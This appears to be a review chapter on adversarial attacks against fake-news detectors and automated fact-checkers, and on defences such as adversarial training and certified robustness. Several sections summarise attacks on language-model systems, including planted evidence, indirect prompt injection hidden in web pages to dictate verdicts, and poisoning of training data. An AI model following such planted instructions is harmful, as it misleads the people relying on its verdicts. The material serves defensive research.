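People who pass on a false claim often adapt it to their own views. *MPCG* (Chong, Tang and Tung, 2025) simulated this with a language model that played a Democrat, a Republican and a moderate. The simulation started from 678 claims that PolitiFact's journalists had fact-checked. In the first round, each persona restated the original claim in about 20 words and could use some background material. In the second and third rounds, it could also use claims from earlier rounds. This produced 10,170 new claims.

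The classifiers had to label each claim as true, half true or false, using the evidence that PolitiFact had gathered for the original claim. The table gives F-scores as percentages. DeBERTa is a relative of BERT. The last two models had no examples to learn from.

| Classifier | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 64.4 | 33.3 | 37.4 | 36.3 |
| DeBERTa, large | 71.7 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 37.8 |
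| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.4 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 41.3 |

The headline fall of up to 49.7 per cent is DeBERTa's relative loss. In absolute terms, DeBERTa loses 35.6 percentage points, slightly less than Llama 2 loses in the CNN test. Nearly all of the loss occurs in the first round.

Chong and colleagues explain this by how far the claims move from the originals. The average cosine similarity to the originals is 0.64 for first-round claims and 0.62 for third-round claims. Reading level follows the same pattern, rising from about ninth grade in the originals to about fourteenth grade in the first round and staying there. The largest change is therefore from a person's claim to a language model's, and later rounds rearrange similar material. The trained classifiers' scores also had little room to fall further, since guessing among three equally common labels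 gives an F-score of about 33.

Much of the drop may instead come from a change in how the claims were labeled. PolitiFact's journalists labeled the original claims, but Llama 3.1 8B labeled all the new ones. That change happens once, between the originals and the first round, which is also where the scores collapse. If many of Llama's labels are wrong, even a perfectly robust classifier would appear to fail in the first round, and its score would then stay level because the labels would remain equally inaccurate.

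The results give reason to doubt the labels. As a classifier, Llama 3.1 8B reached an F-score of only 44.4 on first-round claims, measured against labels it had itself assigned through a different series of questions. The evidence is also a problem, because PolitiFact collected it to check a different claim. A separate tool rated 231 of 300 sampled claims as verifiable, but 203 of those only with a web search, which the classifiers did not have. The halved scores are therefore poor evidence of how robust the classifiers are. Fact-checkers could label a sample of the new claims to show how much of the drop is real.

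### Does a restyled text keep its label?

Whether a restyled text keeps its correct label depends on what the label describes. If the label records whether the text is true, a change of tone should not affect it. A false story about a cancer cure is still false when rewritten in the style of CNN, so a detector that accepts the new version has made a mistake.

The rewriting has to preserve the facts, and it mostly seems to. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract the central claim from one version of an article and judge whether the other version supported it. It judged that the claim was supported in 86 to 89 per cent of the pairs. This check is lenient, since GPT-3.5 had also done the rewriting, and it covered articles rewritten in an objective tone, not the imitations of CNN and the National Enquirer. It also ignores smaller changes, such as the "allegedly" that GPT-3.5 added in one sample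 to an accusation the original stated flatly. If about one article in eight had lost its central claim, that could explain the losses of three to six points on GossipCop but not a loss of 30 points on LUN.

Tahmasebi and colleagues had an expert compare 30 rewritten PolitiFact articles with their originals. The expert found no factual changes in the ten neutral versions, but found some in three of the ten negative ones, mostly because the model had altered quotations to make them sound negative. These samples are very small, but they suggest that a neutral tone, which disguises fake stories best, also preserves their content most faithfully.

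Real news in a tabloid style is harder to judge. A detector that calls it false is wrong, but a credibility classifier has a wider task, and sensational treatment is a fair reason to trust a report less. Such articles make up half of each restyled test set, and every one that a detector flags counts as an error.

A propaganda label partly describes a text's wording, so rewriting the text in a blander style can remove the reason for the label, as some of XARELLO's replacements may have done. A classifier is then right to change its answer. Not every rewriting removes the reason, however. When TREPAT turned "verified facts" into "confirmed data" in the sentence about the Guardian, it kept the insinuating remark that the newspaper had retreated "very quietly", and an annotator might well mark the sentence again. Nobody knows how often the label still applies after rewriting, because TREPAT's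 two linguists were told not to assess credibility.

Hyperpartisan news has the opposite problem. Its articles are labelled by publisher, so an article keeps its label even if rewriting removes everything partisan from it. Lai cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues in which style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles fairly well, with an F-score of 0.78, but separated fake from real news poorly, at 0.46. Partisan tone is thus useful evidence of partisanship, and there is some reason for a classifier to change its answer when the tone disappears. But changing the tone may still leave an article slanted in what it reports and what it leaves out.

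Testers could settle many of these cases by having annotators apply the original guidelines to the restyled texts. A propaganda attack would count as successful only if the annotators still marked a technique in a sentence the classifier did not flag. Until then, the strongest evidence of a weakness comes from false stories in a neutral tone, such as the 128 that Llama stopped detecting, because their label depends on factual claims that neutral rewriting appears to preserve.

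## How are systems that rely on evidence or social context tested?

Systems that check facts or look at how people respond to a story use information beyond the text, and an attacker can interfere with that information too. In their July 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues sort attacks by whether they alter the content, the social context, the evidence or the process of verification. They find that researchers have studied the misuse of language models much more than attacks on verification systems built from these models, although work on such attacks is growing. The comparison is rough because they counted only the papers their survey cites.

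### Where a fact-checking pipeline can fail

A fact-checking pipeline takes a claim, searches for documents about it, selects evidence from them and gives a verdict. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), another survey, describes attacks that change the claim, the evidence or both.

Each stage can fail while the others work. For example, a system might check the false claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The story comes from Scoopertino, a website that publishes satire about Apple. If the claim refers to Connery only indirectly, the system may search for the wrong person. Even if the claim is clear, the search may return pages that repeat the story but not the original article. A good search can also return a forged page. Even with the Scoopertino article as evidence, the model may not identify it as satire.

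Let r be the share of claims for which the search finds the necessary evidence, v the accuracy of the verdicts on those claims, and w the accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = r × v + (1 − r) × w.

If r and v are both 0.9 and w is 0.3, the system is right 84 per cent of the time. An attack that lowers r to 0.5 reduces this to 60 per cent without affecting the model that gives the verdicts. BODEGA's fact-checking task cannot measure the effect of such an attack, because it supplies the evidence and so tests only the verdict stage. Wei and colleagues recommend measuring retrieval separately from verdicts, since a system can retrieve a false document and still reach the right verdict.

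### Claims that are hard to check

*The FEVER2.0 Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that was an early test of whole pipelines. Eight systems checked claims against Wikipedia, and five teams produced claims to defeat them. Every system's score fell under attack. One team then submitted a repaired system, which withstood the attacks better than its first version.

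According to *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), the two most successful attacks used claims that require several steps of reasoning, while another team wrote its claims by hand. To check where the director of the film *Bullitt* was born, for instance, a system has to find the page that says who directed it and then the page about that person, and it fails if it misses either one.

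The organisers scored attacks by "potency" and systems by "resilience", measures that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues had proposed in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. Both measures take into account whether the attackers' claims are correct. This reduces the credit for attacks like the BODEGA example in which changing a film's date made the claim false and the classifier's new answer right.

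Newer systems search the open web and use a large language model to interpret what they find. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems on 1,642 claims, about half of them true. They had a language model reword each claim to make it harder to search for or reason about, while trying to keep its factual content. They developed the rewordings against a separate stand-in model, so the attack did not need repeated access to the three systems. The table shows accuracy on the original claims, on versions with look-alike characters and on the reworded claims.

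| System | Original | Look-alike characters | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 59.7% | 51.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 71.9% | 53.7% |

LEMMA and DEFAME did little better than guessing on the reworded claims. Look-alike characters, which worked well against the RoBERTa fact-checker in the 2024 competition, were much less effective here.

Some of the new verdicts may be right, because the rewordings include conditional and speculative phrasing. A claim that something may have happened is weaker than a claim that it did, and evidence against the stronger claim does not always refute the weaker one. Ou and colleagues checked for contradictions automatically and had people review borderline cases, but a hedged claim can be weaker than the original without contradicting it.

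It is also unclear whether the search or the reasoning failed. The systems' explanations changed more when an attack succeeded than when it failed, but either different search results or different reasoning about the same results could cause this. Researchers could distinguish these causes by giving the systems the reworded claim with the evidence they had found for the original.

Ou and colleagues also note that their stand-in model often found published fact-checks containing the original claim and its verdict. Rewording may therefore work partly by hiding the published verdict. If so, the effect could be smaller on a claim that nobody has checked yet, though the system would probably also be less accurate on that claim even without rewording.

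### False pages in the search results

An attacker who can influence search results can mislead a system without changing the claim. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured the effect of placing one false article at the top of the results. They generated 15,476 articles about invented worlds, so that models could not answer from memory, and asked six models 587 questions about them, ten times each under each condition. In the attack condition, the top result of the first search was a false article. The true articles were still available, and the models could make as many further searches as they were likely to need.

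GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 48.4 to 16.7 per cent. The models hardly searched more when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page readings per question, compared with 6.5 without the false article. People using the same search tool scored 98 per cent without the false article and 93 per cent with it. The sample was small and came from only one of the four invented worlds, but these scores show that the questions were answerable.

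The test used questions instead of claims to verify, and it always put the attacker first in the search results. The invented setting removed any background knowledge that might make a model doubt a false article. That is a fair model of breaking news, when nobody knows much yet, but it probably exaggerates the danger for well-known subjects. Newer models may search more carefully than GPT-5, which dates from 2025.

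### Planted evidence against agentic fact-checkers

Agentic fact-checkers use language models to plan the work, run searches and combine the results. InFact, for example, breaks a claim into smaller questions and answers each separately. For the Connery claim, one question might be what kind of source first published the story. An answer that identifies Scoopertino as satire can correct the verdict even if other answers are wrong.

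He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact2Fiction*, tested whether this structure protects InFact and DEFAME from planted evidence. They used AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have judged. Each claim comes with a store of web evidence, averaging 823 items. For each system, they kept only the claims it had judged correctly, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact, and added false items amounting to 1 per cent of the store, or about eight per claim. For comparison, they tested a simple system that searches for the claim without breaking it up. The table shows how many correct verdicts each attack reversed.

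| Planted text | DEFAME | InFact | Simple system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare assertion of the wrong answer | 17.8% | 14.6% | 24.2% |
| An instruction to give the wrong verdict | 19.3% | 16.1% | 34.7% |
| False evidence about the whole claim | 33.5% | 35.8% | 42.4% |
| False evidence about each part of the claim | 42.4% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

Splitting a claim into parts gave some protection against false evidence about the whole claim, but almost none when the attacker split it the same way. Planted items made up only 1 per cent of DEFAME's store but 65 per cent of what it retrieved. They made up only 25 per cent of what InFact retrieved, yet the attack reversed slightly more of InFact's verdicts than DEFAME's, so the outcome does not depend only on how much planted evidence a system retrieves.

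The attack also exploits the explanations that fact-checkers give with their verdicts. It uses them to identify the parts of a claim that matter most, and plants more false evidence about those parts. When He and colleagues instead spread the same number of items evenly across the parts, the success rate fell from 46.0 to 33.6 per cent against InFact and from 42.4 to 34.6 per cent against DEFAME. Withholding the explanations would make it harder for readers to check a verdict.

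He and colleagues put the false items directly into the stores. A real attacker would have to publish pages and get a search engine to return them, which might be much harder. The systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model by current standards.

Wei and colleagues point out further weaknesses of agentic systems. An attacker might tamper with their tools or stored memory, or plant an instruction that one agent passes to another. An early mistake, such as breaking up the claim wrongly, can also affect every later step.

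### When the evidence itself is wrong

A verdict model that works correctly can still give a false verdict if its evidence is false. Radhika Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested two small models on 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence came from fact-checking articles, without the sentences that gave away the verdict. On English claims, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.0 per cent with the intact evidence. Deleting some of the most relevant sentences lowered its score to 55.8 per cent. Changing details in those sentences lowered it to 22.1 per cent, and more extensive changes lowered it to 16.8 per cent.

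Only the verdict "refuted" counted as correct in this test. If the altered article no longer refutes the claim, a model that reads it accurately will give a different verdict and be marked wrong. The fall in score therefore shows how strongly the verdict depends on the evidence, but is only weak evidence that the model reasons badly. Language also made a large difference. With the evidence intact, Llama scored 17.9 per cent on Romanian claims and 50.5 per cent after machine translation into English.

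In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much forged evidence changes a model's belief in a false claim. They had a language model distort real news stories into 4,800 false claims, fabricate evidence supporting them, and revise that evidence to remove obvious errors. The models under test then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

For the subtlest false claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence and 3.91 with the revised forgeries. Forgeries made by an older method lowered the rating slightly, to 1.72, so crude evidence may make a model more suspicious. Human experts also found the revised forgeries fairly credible, giving them an average rating of 3.79 out of 5. The forged evidence came without genuine evidence against the claim, so a higher rating does not necessarily show bad reasoning. Shah and Ozgur's results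 are stronger evidence of a weakness in the models, because true articles were available and people managed to use them.

### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

A planted page can also contain instructions for the language model that reads it, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 such instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. About 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of the page's code that browsers do not display. These figures show that the technique is in use, but they do not measure how often people use it to change the verdict on a claim.

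A hidden instruction works only if the system retrieves the page containing it and the model follows it. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured these two steps separately. The study created pages with hidden instructions for 300 scientific claims, using four page designs, and tested them with three search methods. The pages reached the top ten results in 84.5 to 94.1 per cent of cases, depending on the search method. A filter that looked for signs of manipulation reduced this to between 13.8 and 15.8 per cent. The study did not adapt the pages to the filter, so the filter might do worse against an attacker who knew how it worked.

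In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues gave 104 of the pages to two small models that had to judge the claims. They found no confirmed case of a model carrying out the hidden instruction, though four cases per setting remained unclear. This is weak evidence that fact-checkers are safe, because the instructions asked for unrelated tasks, such as encoding text in a cipher, that the models may have been unable to do. The models judged only 38 to 52 per cent of the claims correctly even without an attack.

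He and colleagues planted instructions to give a particular verdict. Against DEFAME and InFact, the instructions reversed only about four more verdicts than a bare assertion of the wrong answer did. They argue that search seldom retrieves such instructions because they do not resemble evidence. That explanation fits InFact, but planted instructions made up 43 per cent of what DEFAME retrieved, so its resistance must have another cause. The simple system was more vulnerable. The instructions reversed 34.7 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 24.2 per cent for the bare assertion.

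### Disguising a claim as another task

In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) tested whether false claims can escape detection in another language or format. They took 5,000 false and 2,000 true headlines from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. A language model turned each headline into a multiple-choice question, a long text to summarise and a short text to translate into English from French, Spanish, Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

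In Aldahoul and Zaki's study, the attacker sees only whether the system labels a text true or false, which is more realistic than BODEGA, where the attacker also sees a score. But they prepared every rewrite in advance and never used the system's labels to improve one. Their results therefore do not show how well a system would withstand an attacker who queries it repeatedly and learns from the labels.

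They report that attacks on plain Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time. Nobody asked the model whether the text was true. An attack counted as successful if the model answered the question, summarised the text or translated it without objecting. Translating a false headline faithfully therefore counted as a failure by the model, although this is what a translator is normally expected to do. When asked directly about misinformation, the model correctly identified 53 per cent of the false headlines and 69 per cent of the true ones.

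Aldahoul and Zaki's own system did far better. It caught 97.4 per cent of the false headlines presented as questions, 99.3 per cent of those presented as summaries and 95.2 to 97.9 per cent of those presented as translations. It also wrongly flagged 5 to 13 per cent of the true texts.

However, the system searches a list of known false headlines for the closest match and uses Llama to determine whether the text is about the same thing, rather than checking claims against evidence in the usual sense. The list contained the 5,000 false headlines that the test texts came from. The results show that such a system can recognise a known falsehood across languages and formats, which is useful because false claims often recur. But it labels a text as factual when nothing on the list matches, so the results do not show that it could detect a new falsehood.

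### Comments and sharing patterns

Some detectors also use the comments under an article, which lets an attacker influence the verdict without changing the article. *MALCOM* (2020) presents a program that writes comments for this purpose. Across five detectors from that period, its comments produced the intended verdict about 94 per cent of the time when the aim was "real" and about 93.5 per cent when it was "fake". The program obtained "real" 90 per cent of the time against detectors whose inner workings it could not access.

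The attacker needs less power than BODEGA's rumour task allows, because they only add comments and never edit other people's. The article stays the same, so its correct label does too, and testers don't have to decide whether a rewording has kept its meaning. They still need to check whether the comments look natural and how many the attack requires.

Wei and colleagues describe a later variation in which the attacker reuses real users' comments. A filter for machine-written text would do little to stop it, because people wrote the comments.

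Other detectors represent the spread of an article as a graph, a network whose points are accounts and posts and whose links are interactions such as shares. A graph neural network combines information from linked points, so the accounts that share an article affect its score. In a much simplified detector, the score might be the average suspicion rating of those accounts. If ten accounts rated 0.8 share an article, its score is 0.8. If an attacker gets ten ordinary-looking accounts rated 0.1 to share it too, the score falls to 0.45, below the usual threshold of 0.5.

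Real detectors are more complicated, but Wei and colleagues cite several studies in which false interactions misled them. Some attackers train automated accounts to choose when to interact, to gain influence without being caught. Others tamper with the training data so that the detector learns to make mistakes whenever a particular sharing pattern appears. Researchers have begun to prove limits on what such tampering can do, but Wei and colleagues found no defence in the misinformation literature aimed directly at it or at coordinated campaigns by automated accounts.

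Edit distance cannot measure these attacks because they do not change the text. A more useful limit on the attacker would be the number of accounts they control and how many times each can share or comment before the platform detects the attack. Old accounts with a normal history should count for more than new ones because they are harder to obtain and probably affect the verdict more.

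## Does training on attacks make a classifier robust?

An attack program produces texts that the classifier gets wrong, each with a known correct label. A developer can train the classifier on these texts, which is called adversarial training. It usually helps against the attack that produced the texts, but often much less against other attacks.

### The training loop

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe software that automates the process for published attacks such as TextFooler. Adversarial training has four steps.

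1. The developer trains the classifier on ordinary labelled texts.
2. An attack program looks for an adversarial version of each training text, using the classifier as it now stands.
3. The developer gives each altered text the label of its original and trains the classifier on the altered texts, with or without the originals.
4. The attack program starts again on the updated classifier, because its weak points have changed.

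In symbols, the aim is to find the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(s_θ(x′), y) ].

Here x is a training text, y is its correct label, S(x) is the set of permitted rewordings, and s_θ is the classifier's score with parameters θ. L is the loss, a penalty for error, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For the propaganda sentence that begins "Despite the hysteria of the left", the loss is 0.05 for the original and 0.79 for the version with "Given". The inner maximum selects the rewording of each text with the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of these losses over all the training texts.

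Each part of this is difficult with text. The developer has to choose S(x) before training, and *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, gives this as the reason other kinds of change easily fool the trained model. S(x) is also too large to search in full, so an attack program finds a damaging rewording but not necessarily the worst one. Keeping the label y assumes that the rewording preserves the meaning. If an attack changes a film's date and the developer keeps the label "supported", the classifier learns to accept a claim that the evidence contradicts.

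Repeated attacks also take a lot of computation. BERT-ATTACK averaged 910 queries per news article in BODEGA, so attacking all 60,235 training articles once would take about 55 million runs of the classifier. Developers therefore often attack only part of the training set, skip step 4 or use an attack that needs less computation.

### A detector trained on stored attacks

Cristescu and Spînu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Fake News Detection with Adversarial Training and Model Explainability*, carried out one round of adversarial training. They first trained RoBERTa on about 85,000 news articles, where it reached an F-score of 99.5 per cent. They then attacked it with TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, the last of which makes small changes to spelling. On 800 test articles per attack, the success rates were 86, 81 and 68 per cent respectively.

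The model was retrained on 11,000 articles, half of them altered versions that had fooled it and half the corresponding originals. It then had an F-score of 99 per cent both on a test set built in the same way and on the original data. Retraining lowered its score on unaltered text by about half a point.

These figures show that the model learned to handle the stored examples, which the attacks had made for the old version. Cristescu and Spînu did not report a new attack on the retrained version, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work. The model could also have learned a shortcut. Every altered article in the training set had fooled the old model, so the new one could do well by spotting signs of tampering and reversing the old model's answer. The attacks left many such signs, changing about 34 words per article and replacing "said" more than 700 times, mainly with words such as "aforesaid"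 or "stated". The attacks failed in 530 of the 2,400 attempts on test articles, and running the new model on those failures would show whether it had learned this shortcut.

### The defence against single-word attacks

Xu and colleagues, the MIT group behind SP-Attack, also built a defence, SP-Defense, which trains the classifier for another 20,000 batches of text. Most of the texts in these batches have one replaced word. In half of each batch, the program uses the classifier's gradients to choose the replacement that should do the most damage. This takes only one calculation per text, so the program can attack the current classifier at every step. The other half is a random mixture of unaltered texts, texts with a random replacement, and texts with a replacement that is much more common under another label.

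Xu and colleagues then ran SP-Attack on the retrained classifiers. The table shows the results, in per cent, for BERT before and after the defence. The last column is A × (1 − R), calculated from the two columns before it.

| Task | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.7 → 94.3 | 82.7 → 33.7 | 16 → 63 |
| Film reviews | 87.7 → 87.5 | 93.5 → 61.8 | 6 → 33 |
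| Short sentiment texts | 80.6 → 79.3 | 82.1 → 68.8 | 14 → 25 |
| Hate speech | 94.5 → 93.7 | 92.1 → 64.4 | 7 → 33 |

The defence worked best on news topics, where the attack succeeded on 33.7 per cent of texts, compared with 82.7 per cent for the undefended classifier. Chandler reports this result as a cut from 66 per cent, but that figure is for a rival defence that replaces words at random. On the other three tasks, the attack still succeeded on more than 60 per cent of texts. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the defence made almost no difference on film reviews (73.2 per cent before and 73.4 after).

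Part of the gain applies only to texts the classifier has trained on. The measure ρ is the share of text and word pairs in which the word cannot change the classifier's label for the text. It rose from 86.4 to 99.8 per cent on film reviews from the training set, but only from 77.2 to 83.1 per cent on new reviews.

The defence lowered the success rates of three other attacks, TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, in 20 of 24 comparisons. All three replace words, as SP-Attack does, so they are not a hard test of whether the gain carries over. Xu and colleagues did not test misinformation classifiers.

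### Training a classifier to ignore style

Wu and colleagues, who fooled detectors with imitations of CNN and the National Enquirer, also proposed a remedy called SheepDog. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article twice, once in a tone typical of reliable outlets ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and once in a tone typical of unreliable ones ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). The training then minimises the sum of three losses:

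L = L_news + L_style + L_attr.

L_news is the usual penalty for misclassifying the original article. L_style measures how far the predictions for the two rewrites differ from the prediction for the original. L_attr penalizes errors in an extra task, where the classifier predicts why an article is fake (for instance, because it lacks credible sources). GPT-3.5 provides the training labels for this task.

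The next table compares SheepDog with the plain RoBERTa model it builds on, using F-scores in per cent.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, original | SheepDog, original | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 75.8 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 93.0 | 52.5 | 85.6 |

SheepDog's scores on unaltered articles did not fall, and on LUN they rose by 11 points. LUN's test articles come from new publishers, so a model that has learned house styles does worse there even without an attack. Nearly all the benefit comes from the rewrites. The F-score on restyled LUN articles was 53.3 per cent without the rewrites and 84.8 per cent without the extra task.

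The choice of tones for the training rewrites made a large difference on LUN. When Wu and colleagues used "sensational" as the only unreliable tone, the F-score on restyled articles was about 86 per cent, compared with about 77 per cent for "emotionally triggering". The sensational tone is probably closer to the tabloid imitations in the test. If so, part of SheepDog's success comes from training on rewrites that resemble the attack.

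Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, replaced the fixed tones with a search for rewriting instructions that confuse the detector. In each of ten rounds, their program, AdStyle, gives a language model the earlier instructions, along with how badly each one confused the detector, and prompts it for new ones. AdStyle tries 30 instructions on a sample of 30 articles, then trains the detector on rewrites produced with three of those instructions. The instructions soon become strange, with one specifying a "haunting and macabre tone".

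Park and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random fake article a higher score than a random real one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On PolitiFact articles rewritten in the styles of four publishers, the average AUC was 0.855 for an ordinary detector, 0.901 for SheepDog and 0.940 for AdStyle. On GossipCop the scores were much closer, at 0.845, 0.867 and 0.872. AdStyle also did slightly better than the ordinary detector on unaltered PolitiFact articles (0.946 against 0.936).

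GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the main test rewrites, so AdStyle might have learned to handle only that model's prose. Park and colleagues checked this by having Gemini Pro restyle the PolitiFact test articles. AdStyle still outperformed the ordinary detector, with an AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.831.

AdStyle leaves out attacks that make fake news look real and real news look fake. It looks for instructions that reduce the detector to guessing and avoids those that push the AUC far below 0.5, on the grounds that they must have damaged the content. But attacks that swap how real and fake news look would lower the AUC that far even if they kept every fact.

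Training on attacks also works to some extent against malicious comments. *CogniDir* (2025) reports that training a fake-news detector on such comments lowered the attacks' average success rate by 45 per cent, to 0.116.

### What happens with a different attack

Morris and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 3,000 short sentiment texts and then measured its accuracy under several attacks. All figures are percentages. The Pruthi attack makes small misspellings.

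| Attack used in training | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Pruthi | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 23.5 | 2.2 | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| DeepWordBug, 20 passes | 76.4 | 35.1 | 4.8 | 57.1 | 27.6 |
| DeepWordBug, 75 passes | 73.2 | 44.7 | 13.4 | 58.3 | 32.8 |
| TextFooler, 20 passes | 61.9 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 52.6 | 39.4 |

Long training on DeepWordBug's misspellings nearly doubled accuracy under that attack, but the network's accuracy under TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, was still only 13.4 per cent. The training did not help against Pruthi, although that attack also uses misspellings. Training on TextFooler generalised better to DeepWordBug and BAE, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 15 percentage points.

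Because of this loss of accuracy, a falling attack success rate can mislead. Training the network on TextFooler attacks lowered the Pruthi attack's success rate from 24 to 15 per cent of the texts that the network classified correctly when unaltered. But the network classified fewer texts correctly under the Pruthi attack than it had before the training, because its accuracy on unaltered texts had fallen so much.

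A loss of 15 points is not typical. The loss with SP-Defense was never more than 1.3 points, and SheepDog caused none. One likely reason is that Morris and colleagues' software replaces the original training texts with altered ones, while the other two methods keep some or all of the originals. Morris and colleagues also trained a small network on little data.

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, tested more combinations, using character-level changes such as shuffled letters, missing vowels and inserted symbols. They trained RoBERTa on one kind of change and tested it on the same kind or a different one. For labelling parts of speech, the average gain from this training was 16 percentage points when the kinds matched and 1 point when they differed. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the gains were 20 and 3 points. The gap was smaller for toxic comments, the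 task closest to moderation, where the gains were 12 and 7 points.

Training on one kind of change sometimes made a model worse on another. For example, training on fully shuffled words made the part-of-speech model up to 8 points worse on words with inserted symbols. Training on one change tended to protect against similar ones, so a gain against one misspelling attack may be some evidence of robustness to similar attacks, but little evidence of robustness to synonyms or rewriting.

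A developer can respond by training on many attacks at once. When Eger and Benz trained on every attack except the one used in the test, the average gains were 4, 10 and 9 points on the three tasks. This is clearly better than training on a single attack that differs from the one in the test, but on the first two tasks it is at most half the gain from training on the tested attack itself.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to depend less on knowing the attack in advance. A language model writes several rewordings of each incoming text, a group of detectors scores them all, and a separate network weights the scores. Adversarial training alternates between the detectors and this network, with separate data for each, so that the weights do not reflect examples the detectors have memorised. Chai and colleagues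 report better accuracy on rumours, hate speech and extremist content, under both known and new attacks. The method assumes that the detectors will classify most of the rewordings correctly. This is plausible after a one-word attack, which a rewording may well undo, but less certain for a false story in a neutral tone, because the rewordings may be just as neutral.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

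*TextBugger (2018)* pointed out that a defender must know an attack to train on it, while attackers can keep their methods secret and keep changing them. A fair test should therefore be adaptive, meaning that the tester designs an attack to get round the defence, assuming the attacker knows how it works. Rerunning an old attack on the retrained model is a weaker test, and reusing stored adversarial examples is weaker still.

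The four defences with detailed results differ in how far their tests went.

| Defence | Test after training | New search against the defended model? | Attack designed around the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cristescu and Spînu | stored examples from the three training attacks | no | no |
| SP-Defense | SP-Attack, TextFooler, BAE and CLARE | yes | no |
| SheepDog | rewrites in the style of four publishers | no | no |
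| AdStyle | publisher styles, summaries, and rewrites meant to evade detection | not reported | no |

SP-Defense faced the most demanding test, because SP-Attack uses the model's internals to find the words where it is most vulnerable. But Xu and colleagues did not adapt the attack to exploit anything specific to the defence. AdStyle's closest test to an adaptive attack used a paraphraser that had itself been adversarially trained on the same data. AdStyle's AUC in that test was 0.921, compared with 0.831 for an ordinary detector.

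AdStyle's own search could serve as an adaptive attack on both style defences if a tester used it to find instructions that fool the finished detector. The tester would have to allow the instructions that AdStyle avoids during training and check that the rewrites keep the original facts. A tester could also attack SheepDog without changing the style, using TREPAT or BERT-ATTACK, because SheepDog's training does not cover small changes chosen by a search.

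Defended credibility classifiers have done poorly when attacked directly. In the 2024 competition, the winning team changed most of the adversarially trained RoBERTa's answers on every task, although few of the team's fact-checking examples kept their meaning. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) observe in *CERT-ED* that later attacks routinely break defences of this kind, and that a defence tested only by experiment offers no guarantee against an adaptive attacker.

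Any attack finds a loss that is at most the inner maximum in the training objective, so a better search could lower the 63 per cent for SP-Defense on news topics. Ruling that out requires an upper limit on the loss that holds for every text in S(x).

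## What can be proved by bounding the network's computation?

An upper limit on the loss must cover rewordings that no attack has tried. A program can compute such a limit by bounding, layer by layer, how much the network's internal values can change as the text varies within S(x). If the bounds show that the final score cannot cross the threshold, the calculation is a certificate that the label for that text cannot change.

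### A set built from synonyms

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) builds S(x) from lists of synonyms. Let A(xᵢ) be the set containing the i-th word of x and its permitted substitutes. S(x) contains every text whose i-th word comes from A(xᵢ) for every i. A certificate must show that f(x′) = f(x) for all of these texts, which are far too many to check one by one. Ten words with eight synonyms each give 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, texts. The film reviews in the paper had a median of 10^31 variants, and one had 10^271.

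Each word can have up to eight substitutes, chosen from its nearest neighbours among word embeddings that keep antonyms apart. A language model then rejects substitutes that make the text much less probable. Each word's list of substitutes depends only on the original text, so an attacker cannot move from synonym to synonym until the meaning is lost.

Giving all synonyms the same embedding would make swapping them have no effect, but words with opposite meanings would end up sharing an embedding too. Jia and colleagues found that, because synonyms have synonyms of their own, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would get the same embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

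### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no text in S(x) changes the answer. It is sound if every certificate it issues is correct, and complete if it issues a certificate whenever the answer is the same throughout S(x). Checking every text in S(x) is both sound and complete.

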